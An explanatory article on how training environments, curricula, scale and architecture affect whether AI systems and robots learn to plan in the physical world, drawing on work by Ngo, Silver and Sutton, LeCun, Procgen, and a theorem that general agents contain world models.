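# How training environments and curricula affect whether AI systems learn to plan in the physical world

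## What planning, environments and curricula are

Planning, in artificial intelligence (AI), means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the longer-run consequences of the alternatives. Engineers write a planning procedure into some AI systems. Researchers disagree about what it takes for other systems to learn one through training. Some hold that a system becomes a general planner only if its training environments reward planning and come in an order it can learn from. Others attribute general planning to the system's size, its architecture, or the human text and video it learned from first. This dispute tends to mix three questions: whether a system plans at all, whether its planning carries over to new environments, and whether it works in the physical world. A system may plan only in familiar environments, and planning that carries over to new ones may still fail in the physical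 world.

### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose someone asks a robot to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The robot is the *agent*, the system that acts. The *state* is everything about the kitchen at a given moment that affects what can happen next, including where the coffee capsules are, how much water the tank holds and whether the cupboard is shut. The robot has no direct access to the state. It has only *observations*, in this case camera images and readings from its own joints, which leave out most of the kitchen. In a "make coffee" episode from *Ego2World* (2026), a project that turns first-person cooking videos into simulated worlds, the agent's record initially places the cup in the coffee area with a confidence of 0.92. The record also lists a capsule with a confidence of 0.40 and no position, because the agent has not yet seen inside the refrigerator or the storage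 cabinet. The simulator holds the true state, which the agent does not receive.

An *action* is anything the robot can do, such as pulling a handle, and the *transition rules* determine how each action changes the state. A *policy* maps the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to its next action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of action a at time t given the history h and the task g. Every agent that acts has a policy, and planning is one way of computing it.

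A *world model* is information that lets a system predict the next state from the current state and an action, whether engineers supplied it or the system learned it. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The narrower sense is more useful here because a planner needs to predict the results of its own actions, and a system that only predicts how a video will continue cannot provide that. The *horizon* is the number of dependent steps between a decision and the outcome used to judge it. If the robot picks a cup too tall for the machine, nothing goes wrong until several steps later, when the cup will not fit under the spout.

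### Routines, reactions and plans

A robot that makes a good cup of coffee may have planned its actions, or it may be replaying a memorised sequence of movements tied to the scene in which it learned them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found such memorisation in several vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning images and instructions into movements and are usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. The models scored above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks whose test scenes barely differ from the training scenes. When the researchers moved the objects, the success rate nearly collapsed. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where it had stood, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the dressing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar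 failure, in which models told to pick up a different object carried on with the original one.

Both sets of tests date from 2025. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI introduced in September 2026, comes close to the maximum score on the LIBERO family. But it did so after preparation on the benchmarks' training material and with up to ten times the usual number of steps.

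A reactive policy that generalises is much better than a routine. It recognises a mug wherever the mug stands and moves the hand there, so it can cope with a new kitchen. But it does not compare possible futures. Setting the milk carton down in front of the cupboard that holds the cups causes no immediate problem but blocks the next step. A decision-time planner would predict the blockage and put the carton elsewhere. A reactive policy with enough practice may also have learned to keep cupboard doors clear, in which case an observer could not tell the two robots apart until some new obstacle made them behave differently.

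### Planning that engineers build and planning that training produces

Engineers can write the planning procedure themselves. In *tree search*, the program starts from the current state and uses a model to work out where each available action would lead. It repeats this from each resulting state, building a tree of possible futures, then scores the branches and takes the first action on the best one. For a chess program, the model is the rules of chess, but for a kitchen, someone has to write the equivalent. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simulated robot a symbolic description of the planning problem, and an object enters that description only after it has appeared in the robot's camera images.

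Engineers can also write only the search and have the system learn the model through training. MuZero, a game-playing program, applies tree search to a learned model of its environment. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) does something similar in simulated kitchens, where a robot has to find a refrigerator that starts out of view. The developers tested it in held-out layouts, which they had not used in training. Because the planning objective includes a term for uncertainty, the robot first turns towards the parts of the room it has not seen, then heads for the refrigerator once the refrigerator is in view.

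A *model-free agent* has no built-in world model or search procedure. It is trained by reward to map observations to actions, so if it plans, it learned to do so in training. Definitions of planning that presuppose an explicit model would rule out this possibility. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore use a less demanding definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which requires that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They argue that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban meets all three conditions.

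Building a planner into a system does not guarantee better results. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems, all running on the same language model, on simulated household tasks. ReAct, in which the model writes a short rationale, takes one step and observes the result, succeeded in 45.3% of runs. A system that plans symbolically towards subgoals proposed by the model succeeded in 32%, and one that searches over weighted guesses about the task's goals and the locations of unseen objects succeeded in 33%. The researchers adapted all three from published designs, so the ranking may not hold for the originals. The language model inside ReAct may also be doing some planning of its own, so the result does not show that planning is useless.

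### Environments, tasks and trajectories

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an *environment* as an executable rule set:

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

S is the set of possible states, A the actions and T the transitions. O is the set of observations, Ω the interface that produces them from the state, and Y the feedback, which may be a score, a unit test result or a signal that the episode has ended. A *task* is a goal within one environment, with its constraints, starting conditions and success test. An example is "Brew one cup, starting from the door, without touching the good china." The environment has its own rules, such as that the machine will not brew with its lid open. A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of a single attempt.

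The definitions matter because developers have used "environment scaling" for quite different activities. A team that records ten thousand more attempts at the same coffee task in the same kitchen has more trajectories. If it adds tea, toast and washing-up, it has more tasks. It has more environments only if the rules the agent faces change, for example if the coffee machine has a lever instead of a button, a suction cup replaces the gripper, or feedback comes only when somebody tastes the result.

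Zhang and colleagues give "from the agent's side" an exact meaning by defining a distance between two environments. Each policy in a chosen set runs for H steps in both environments, and the distance is the largest difference any policy produces between the resulting probability distributions over observations, actions and feedback. If the distance is zero, the environments are indistinguishable to those policies, however different the underlying code. Many methods produce tasks and trajectories together, so the paper classifies each method by its main product. It counts a method as environment scaling only if it delivers a reusable environment with changed rules. EnvScaler qualifies because it constructs new tool interfaces and interaction rules, while the paper classes InfiniteWeb as task scaling.

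An unfamiliar kitchen is hard to classify in this scheme because real kitchens differ in both level and transitions. A *level* is one configuration of an adjustable environment, such as a single maze layout or floor plan. If only the cupboards are in different places, the level has changed but the rules are the same. If the hob is an induction hob and will not heat the pot, the transitions have changed too. Success across a thousand generated floor plans is therefore weaker evidence about how a system will perform in the next real kitchen than it may appear.

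A *curriculum* is the choice and order of the levels, tasks or data a system trains on. The coffee robot's curriculum might begin with a loaded machine and a cup under the spout, so that pressing one button earns the reward. Later levels would have an empty tank, cups in different places and hidden capsules. People can fix the order in advance, or an algorithm can pick each new level based on the agent's results so far.

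### How agents and language models learn

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Zhu defines the aim for a general agent as finding the single policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over environments and tasks. This aim does not include planning itself, so training favours planning only where it brings more reward than habit does, and only if the agent happens to try something like planning in the first place. A long horizon makes learning harder, because a reward that arrives when the coffee is finished does not show which of the preceding forty actions led to it.

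Developers usually train language models in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across an enormous body of text. The text contains many descriptions of actions and their results, so, as Zhu notes, learning to predict it may also teach the model something about how the world behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on selected examples of good responses, which can include worked plans or records of tool use. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model then makes its own attempts at tasks, and an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison of the final state with the desired one, determines the reward. The difference that matters for planning is that reinforcement learning trains the model on the results of its own attempts, whereas the earlier stages train it to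 reproduce existing text.

### What general planning in the real world would require

The coffee robot would have to work in settings its developers did not prepare for. Demonstrations of this are still small. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that a humanoid robot from Stanford and Caltech has carried out two tasks in one laboratory kitchen that was new to it.

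It would also have to complete many dependent steps. If a job takes twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that notices an error can often repair it, but the way errors compound explains why systems that look competent at single movements can fail at chores.

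Much of the kitchen stays out of view, so the agent has to decide what to look at. *Seeing What Execution Needs* (2026) tests this with simulated coffee tasks in which the agent has a limited number of camera views. Every method uses the same scripted movements, so differences in success come from how it chooses views and revises beliefs. Outdated information can be worse than none. Muriki and colleagues gave their planners outdated memories, such as one that placed a jug on the dining table when it was in the refrigerator. ReAct's score for task completion, discounted for wasted actions, was 0.71 with accurate memory and 0.52 with outdated memory. In some failed runs where an object was missing from the home entirely, the robot kept returning to places it had already searched.

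Actions can also fail. Grips slip and capsules jam, so the agent must check that a step worked before building on it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists this checking among the things that Astra often struggles to do. The kitchen can also change while a slow model is choosing an action, so the observation behind that choice may be out of date.

Some mistakes cannot be undone. In an informal test from December 2025, *can claude teach me to make coffee*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 directed a person through making coffee. By the author's count, it made three mistakes from which it could not recover without human help. The author estimates that the task takes an experienced person about seven minutes, which gives one such failure per 2.3 minutes of that time, and calls the method very noisy. In simulation, an agent can often succeed by making extra attempts. On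 real robots, safety constraints and mechanical limits largely prevented Astra from doing this.

### How to tell whether a system plans

Evidence of planning comes from a system's behaviour, the inside of its network, and the plans it writes out. Behaviour is the easiest to collect. An agent behaves as a planner would if it solves held-out levels, avoids moves that would spoil a later step, and does better with more computation before it moves. But as Bush and colleagues point out, other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour in the environments studied. The obvious candidate is a large set of learned rules of thumb. Failure can also mislead, because a robot may choose the right step but drop the cup, or reach the step limit while still correcting itself. On RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, Astra's success roughly tripled when the researchers raised the step limit tenfold.

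To look inside a network, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to try to predict something a planner would need to represent, such as which way the agent will push an object several moves from now. The probe might compute the answer itself from information about the scene, so Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw observation and compared the two. Beating the baseline shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. A network replaying a stored route would also contain information about where the agent is going next. Stronger tests check whether the apparent plan changes when its route turns out to be blocked, and whether editing it inside the network changes what the agent does. A probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't plan, since the researchers may have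 looked for the wrong concept, or the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

Written plans, taken alone, are probably the weakest evidence that a system plans, though they are the most tempting to rely on. A model trained on thousands of recipes can list sensible steps for making coffee without predicting anything about the kitchen it is in, and its actions may depend on something other than the list. A model that writes no plan may still compute one internally. A system can also carry out its plan without achieving the goal. In some of the runs that Muriki and colleagues examined, the subgoal-based planner completed its sequence and stopped with the task unfinished, because reaching the end of the sequence did not trigger a check on the goal. A more informative test is to change the written plan, for instance by naming a different cupboard, and see whether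 the robot goes there.

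## Arguments that the environment decides, and replies

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued early on that training environments matter more than most forecasters assume. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of tasks. AGI takes more than planning, but Ngo later told the podcast host Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that planning is a necessary part of it. If few environments lead to AGI, one reason may be that few lead to general planning.

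### Ngo's two questions

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in small steps that lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does on the training task. Every possible setting of the parameters can be pictured as a point on a landscape, with the loss as the height of the ground. Ngo first asks how much lower general systems lie than narrow ones in a given environment. If memorised habits score as well as a planner, training gives no advantage to the planner. He then asks whether the downhill steps lead to the general systems. Training may instead end in a *local minimum*, a shallower valley where a narrow skill works well enough and every small change makes the results worse.

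Suppose a robot that can predict the effects of its actions would make coffee in any kitchen. A half-trained version whose predictions are often wrong may spill more coffee than a robot that acts from habit. If it does, gradual training will strengthen the habits, even though planning would eventually have worked better.

The *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments, training readily produces general systems that do far better than narrow ones. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among those that combine many separate tasks. Training can fail to produce a general system even where one would get the best score, if no series of small improvements leads to it. If the hard paths hypothesis is right, designers would have to find particular features that keep training from settling on narrow skills. Ngo mentions competition between agents, realistic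 simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as candidates.

He assumes that optimisers will stay much as they are and that designers will not build much specific structure into their models. He needs the first assumption because a perfect optimiser would find the lowest point of any loss landscape. In making the second, he follows Richard Sutton, who argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to exploit more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. If both assumptions hold, what a network learns depends mainly on what it trains on.

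### Games, evolution and larger brains

Machines can play chess, Go and StarCraft well without general intelligence, though researchers once expected chess to require it. Training on such games produces systems that are useful only in the game. Ngo's explanation is that networks learn what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise even random feedback. Since feedback always concerns particular tasks, developers have no principled way to reward a system for how well it will do on tasks unlike any in its training. More varied training tasks help but will never cover everything people want AGI to do. *Regularisation*, a set of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, may also help. Ngo thought it unclear whether it could produce the breadth that lets people do mathematics without having evolved for it.

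The games are better evidence about whether planning carries over to other tasks than about whether it develops in the first place. Chess programs such as Deep Blue plan because engineers wrote their search procedures, and that planning does not help with physical tasks such as cooking.

One objection is that humans became generally intelligent although nobody designed their environment for it. Ngo replies that this is an observer selection effect. Only generally intelligent creatures can ask the question, so they will find general intelligence in their own past however rarely it arises. Human evolution therefore proves that a suitable environment can exist, though it is only weak evidence about how common such environments are. The evidence that they are common would be stronger if human history contained nothing unusual, but Ngo lists many things that may have helped, including large groups,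 cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and a versatile voice. If general intelligence needed all of them together, building an environment that leads to it will be hard.

Ngo also imagines that some animal species get brains with as many neurons as a human's, without adding weight or using more energy. Humans are kept away, and only the animals' brains evolve, not their bodies, for about a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that most would instead gain more narrow skills and never get as far as advanced mathematics, because many animals are too solitary to benefit from communication, cannot handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence wouldn't help them.

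This argument rests on intuition, since nobody can run the experiment, and Ngo admits that it does not fully escape the selection effect, because other animals share ancestors with humans. If sexual selection, for example, was a key requirement for intelligence, those animals would already have it but a training environment would not. So even if many species became intelligent, that would be weak evidence that developers face an easy path.

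Developers have one advantage over evolution, because they can give a system human culture from the start. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later exchange, includes the argument that chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture in which general intelligence would have been useful, whereas AI systems train inside one. In the 2020 essay, Ngo accepted this advantage for language but doubted that it extended to everything else. He expected flexible interaction with objects to be very difficult to simulate, and thought even the best video games of the time were far from supporting it. For robots, this is the most serious part of his argument, because realistic practice with objects is scarce, unlike text.

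### Whether environments were the limit

In the discussion under the essay, one commenter argued that environments were not what was holding researchers back at the time, and that few researchers would name a lack of unsolved ones as their main problem. The commenter granted that new datasets had sometimes unlocked progress, as the image collection ImageNet did, but gave several counterexamples. Go had not been hard for lack of a simulator. Agents struggled with a standard set of 57 Atari games, and adding several hundred more would not have helped. They also did poorly on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, though the levels varied widely. OpenAI's Universe project failed despite offering a huge number of tasks. Collecting the text was not the hard part of building GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and training did not get through all of the text even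 once. The commenter added that in reinforcement learning, more compute is more data, because the agent generates its data by acting.

Ngo replied that progress on existing environments is poor evidence about what better ones would have produced. But he agreed that the claim that environments were holding AI back at that moment was much weaker than his claim about the coming decades. He then asked whether researchers given algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI. If not, environments will become the limit unless someone works on them first. He suggested that a copy of GPT-3's training text, with careful annotations of good and bad reasoning, might already be a better environment for the methods of 2020.

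The commenter and Ngo are partly answering different questions. The commenter's examples show what held back scores on known benchmarks, while Ngo's complaint was that high scores on those benchmarks had not brought generality. A defender of the scale view can still reply that generality also came with size. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that GPT-3 demonstrates that the problems of small networks vanish as networks grow, and that large networks become more general. It also predicts that other systems will draw on large models to understand the world, so a robot would not have to learn everything in its own environment. Data still matters on this view, since GPT-3 got its abilities from a very large and varied body of text, but the view implies that such data is easy enough to find.

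### Whether another architecture would reason from the same text

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, developed an objection that he had first raised in the discussion with Ngo. He suspected that evolution took so long to produce humanlike intelligence because of chicken-and-egg problems, such as speakers and listeners being useless without each other. An AI system doesn't face this problem because language already exists. GPT-3 had learned many humanlike concepts just by predicting text, so Byrnes concluded that its environment was adequate and that its architecture limited it. A *transformer*, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, learns more from the same text than older types do, so some future architecture might learn to reason from it.

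Ngo accepted the point about language and edited his essay. In reply to Rohin Shah's draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, he also agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Shah, a researcher, had moved in the same direction. Ngo did not change his mind about reasoning. He saw GPT-3's success at language, arguably without reasoning, as the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though significantly weaker. Each system had mastered a task that people associated with general intelligence but that turned out not to require it. Ngo therefore thought that training on language alone might level off before any successor to GPT-3 could reason. Shah largely agreed but did not rule out that more scale would be enough.

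The disagreement depends on what a "better architecture" means. It could mean a network that is more powerful in general and, as a side effect, can reason in ways that a transformer cannot, which is compatible with Ngo's view. Or it could mean a network with a bias towards reasoning, which would account for much of what Ngo attributes to the environment. Byrnes meant roughly the second. He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches ahead because engineers programmed the search. He guessed that an ordinary network trained to imitate such a search might run it a million times less efficiently. He also thought that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how long it can deliberate. Byrnes held these views with very low confidence, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with them.

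By the time Filan interviewed him, Ngo was less sure of the assumption that designers would build in little structure. He said tree search seemed really hard to learn, and he saw no reason to leave it out if engineers could build it in. He still doubted that explicit reasoning needed a new architecture, because he thought it was closely related to pattern recognition. He said it was a very open question how much structure a system needs from its designers.

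### What became of the worry about text

Language models did learn to reason. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) extrapolated the trend at the time to systems that would, within three years, complete half of the self-contained, easily verified tasks that take a professional a month. Recall of familiar text cannot explain much of how such systems would do this.

But developers used more than text prediction to get there. OpenAI trained o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool, by reinforcement learning on a wide range of browsing and reasoning problems, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, learned by continually interacting with a formal proof checker. It also used a search procedure supplied by engineers,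 so its success does not support any single position.

Ngo can claim that reasoning models needed new training tasks, with feedback on whether the reasoning worked, to gain abilities that text prediction had not given them. Defenders of pretraining can answer that the later training mostly brought out abilities the models had already learned from text. The models' success does not establish either claim, because the leading ones had both kinds of training. Byrnes's prediction looks weaker in hindsight, because most reasoning models are still transformers, as far as is publicly known, and they get around the fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

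### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to go further than adding practice problems to a model trained on text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they contend that learning from human data will hit limits that only an agent's own experience can overcome. They expect four changes, listed in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Agents will live in long streams of experience instead of today's short conversations. They will act and observe in the environment directly. Their rewards will be based on the results of their actions, not on a human's prior judgement. They will plan and reason about that experience, and no longer only in human terms.

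The fourth change depends on the other three. A model that learns only from human reasoning has no independent way to discover that the reasoning is wrong. An agent that predicts a jar will open, then twists the lid and finds it stuck, has learned something it did not get from text. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* describes the proposal that agents use such observations to correct their reasoning and develop a world model. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

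According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton call for methods such as *temporal abstraction*, which lets an agent treat a long stretch of behaviour like "fetch the milk" as a single step. So they do not claim that experience alone produces planning; the learning algorithm matters too. Ngo's argument about local minima can also be made against their position, because a long stream of experience in one kitchen may reward nothing beyond good habits in that kitchen.

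Zhang and colleagues respond to that risk by calling for more environments, in their strict sense of different executable rules. They argue that the limit on progress has moved from the capacity of models to the supply of experience, and they put the difference between more tasks and more environments into a formula. Let V(E) be the average result that an agent achieves on the tasks of environment E after K steps of adapting to it. Adding tasks in one environment E₀ improves V(E₀). Adding environments improves the average of V(E) over the whole range of environments. The mismatch between them is

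Δ = average over E of |V(E) − V(E₀)|

The formula takes absolute values so that a gain in one environment can't cancel a loss in another. Whenever Δ is above zero, an agent's result in its home environment differs from its results in at least some others. This shows that the two training aims differ, but not how many environments an agent needs before it can cope with a new one, or whether it will cope by planning, since it could also adapt by quick trial and error.

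Zhang and colleagues concede a good deal to several rival views. Some researchers would rather improve the few environments that exist, because unreliable feedback spoils both training and measurement. Zhang and colleagues agree that expert design is often the fastest way to a good environment, and reserve automatic generation for cases that need many controlled changes of rules. They also largely agree with those who hold that more tasks in one stable environment bring most of the practical benefit, provided the product will only ever run in that environment. A third group prefers data from real platforms, arguing that agents will learn the quirks of synthetic worlds. Zhang and colleagues reply that real data rarely offers repeated, controlled changes, which researchers need to study adaptation even if the real limit lies in the agent. They still maintain that agents that must adapt to new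 rules, which plainly include household robots, need many environments.

Environments can matter even if better ones don't cause a jump in progress. Greenblatt mostly dismisses the idea of such a jump and predicts a fairly steady pace. His forecast is compatible with a large role for environments, so long as their improvement contributed about as much to past progress. The amount of work the approach takes is another reason for doubt. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance with OpenAI*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, observes that developers may build many simulated environments to teach a narrow set of tasks, while people generalise more widely from far less practice. This suggests that current learning methods lack something that more environments would only partly replace. A defender of environments would answer that people need less practice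 because evolution has already done much of their training.

### LeCun's case for building the planner in

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that designers should build planning into a system rather than leave it to training. In the system he proposes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a perception module estimates the current state and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A learned world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The actor revises the sequence until the predicted cost is low, carries out the first actions, and repeats the process from the new state. A reactive policy can later learn to imitate the results, so that familiar tasks no longer need the full procedure.

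The world model would learn mainly from observation, much as LeCun thinks infants do, with little use of reward. He considers trial and error too slow and dangerous to be the main way of learning in the physical world. The model would also predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. A coffee robot has to predict that a cup will tip over, but not the exact pattern of the spill.

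If LeCun is right, Ngo's second question matters much less, because training no longer has to produce a planning procedure by chance. The environment still affects what the world model learns. A robot that has never seen an induction hob may search carefully through predictions that are all wrong. The value of world models also doesn't show that designers must build them in. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model. That model need not be a separate module. A built-in planner can also do worse than its competitors, as it did in the household tests by Muriki and colleagues.

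### Where the views make different predictions

Most people who hold these positions would accept that environment, scale and architecture all contribute. But the strong forms of the positions imply different results for experiments that researchers can run.

| Experiment | If the environment decides | If scale and pretraining decide | If architecture decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the training environments | Planning appears in some and fails to appear in others | Large pretrained models plan after training in almost any rich environment | Little changes unless the system has a world model and a search procedure |
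| Teach short skills separately, then set a task that needs several | The agent fails unless its training rewarded combining skills | Combination improves with size, without special training | A planner combines the skills by predicting where each one leads |
| Train in one world, test in another with different rules | Planning carries over only after training in many worlds | Broad pretraining carries planning over even from a single world | The search carries over, but the world model must learn the new rules |

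The first experiment needs a fixed model, algorithm and amount of compute, because adding environments usually adds training too, and either could cause an improvement. Experiments that vary the number of environments for language models come closest to this design.

For the second, researchers have to check that each skill works from the state in which the previous one ends. An arm that can pour from an upright jug may fail because the previous skill left the jug on its side, and that failure wouldn't show whether the agent can plan. Ngo told Filan that he expected each tenfold increase in how long a system can act competently to be roughly as difficult as the last. If so, combining skills over longer periods will keep requiring new work, whereas the strong scale view predicts that this ability will come with size.

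The third experiment requires a second world with different rules, since a robot may be able to cope with new furniture by habit alone. Researchers could change what an action does, for instance by making a cupboard lock when the robot closes it, and let the robot observe the change. A robot that plans should then take out the cups before it closes the door.

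## Properties of an environment that make planning pay

Ngo's first question was how far a general system outperforms a narrow one in a given environment. For planning, the answer depends on how much computation it takes to look ahead and how poorly the alternatives perform. A robot with four possible moves has four futures to check for one step ahead, 16 for two and 4,096 for six, whereas a habit takes the same small amount of computation however distant the goal. Planning is worthwhile only where every less demanding strategy does badly enough to justify the extra computation. Often, an environment where one such strategy fails still has another that works.

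### Too many levels to memorise

The simplest alternative to planning is to memorise what worked last time, which fails when the environment has too many variations to store. Ten items can be placed in ten cupboards, one in each, in over 3.6 million ways, so a robot that has memorised a few hundred of these arrangements will rarely see one of them again.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels it takes to stop agents from relying on memorisation. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level, varying the layout, the look of the objects and where things start. For each game, they trained model-free agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, then tested them on held-out levels. In almost every game, agents with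 small training sets did far better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

In many games, agents also scored higher on the training levels once the training set was large enough, although networks usually fit larger datasets less well. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the mix of levels, where general skills learned on one level help the agent complete others.

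The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each success leading to the next level and any failure ending the episode. This is roughly how agents train on the older Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, and judging by the training score, they were making progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games.

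The commenter who disagreed with Ngo pointed out that agents did poorly on Procgen even though its levels varied widely, but those scores partly reflect a deliberately small training set. The usual test allows only 500 training levels, or 200 in the easy version, and Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 games under these rules. Variety also helped only networks that were large enough to learn from it. In the 2019 experiments, larger networks learned faster and generalised better from the same levels, while a small network often used for Atari almost completely failed to train.

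None of this is evidence of planning. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games so that success depends mainly on spotting the important objects and responding with the right movements. An agent that does equally well on old and new levels may simply have learned to react well. Having many levels rules out memorised routes, but the environment needs another property to make reacting well insufficient.

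### Late consequences and moves that cannot be undone

An agent that always takes the action with the best immediate result will do badly if its actions cause problems later, as when the coffee robot blocks the cupboard with the milk. But an agent can learn to avoid delayed problems without predicting them. Many model-free agents store a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that tends to follow. After blocking the cupboard many times, the robot gives a low value to putting things there and avoids the spot by habit. The stored values summarise past experience, so they become misleading when circumstances change. If the milk is moved to a cupboard across the room, the robot will keep the old cupboard clear and may block the new one. Delay therefore favours planning mainly when circumstances also vary, because the agent then faces delayed consequences that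 its stored values do not reflect.

Trial and error is another simple strategy that can work without planning, provided mistakes can be undone. In an ordinary maze, an agent that walks into a dead end can go back and try another corridor, losing only time. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there and the level is lost. On an unfamiliar level, the agent has to recognise the trap before it makes the move, which is one reason Sokoban is useful to researchers looking for planning inside neural networks.

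Irreversible moves don't guarantee planning either. An agent might learn a cautious rule, such as keeping boxes away from walls, which fails when a target is beside a wall. Training in simulation also reduces the penalty for mistakes, because the simulator starts a new episode after every failure. The agent can fail thousands of levels and memorize the common traps, so it needs foresight only for traps that training did not include.

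### Goals that change between episodes

A robot that only ever makes coffee can store one good response to each situation. If it may next have to make tea, make toast or put everything away, it would need a separate set of responses for each task and each combination of tasks. Information about how the kitchen works is useful for all of them. For example, knowing that the kettle heats water helps with making both tea and pasta.

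Richens, Abel and colleagues made this intuition precise in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition rules that never change. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal may require the agent to reach a given state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained, as in "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and joined by "or". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

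The agent is allowed a *failure rate* of up to δ, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 90% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that if the agent's failure rate is at most δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

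|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This works for every transition in the environment. The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, whatever its architecture and however it was trained.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.056 at depth 201, so halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. At depth 2 the bound is about 0.79, which rules out nothing. A weak agent can also give a useful bound if its goals are deep enough. At depth 201, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still gives a bound of about 0.16.

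The bound is much less useful for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.011 at depth 201 with δ = 0.2, which is larger than the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. This matters for a household robot because some of the worst accidents are rare.

### How the agent's choices reveal what it knows

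The proof gives the agent goals that amount to a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a worn coffee machine works when a robot presses its button. The robot will press the button ten times, returning to the machine each time. If it starts by raising its left arm, it achieves the goal if the machine works at most k times, and if it starts by raising its right arm, the machine has to work more than k times. The observer can tell which bet the robot chose just by seeing which arm it raises.

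If the machine works 70% of the time, a perfect agent betting on the number of successes in ten presses chooses "more than k" while k is small. That bet wins 65% of the time at k = 6 but only 38% at k = 7, so the agent switches to "at most k" at seven. From this switch, an observer can infer that the machine's probability of working is about 0.7. More presses give a finer estimate. An agent with a failure rate δ above zero may switch a little too early or too late, so the bound widens as δ grows.

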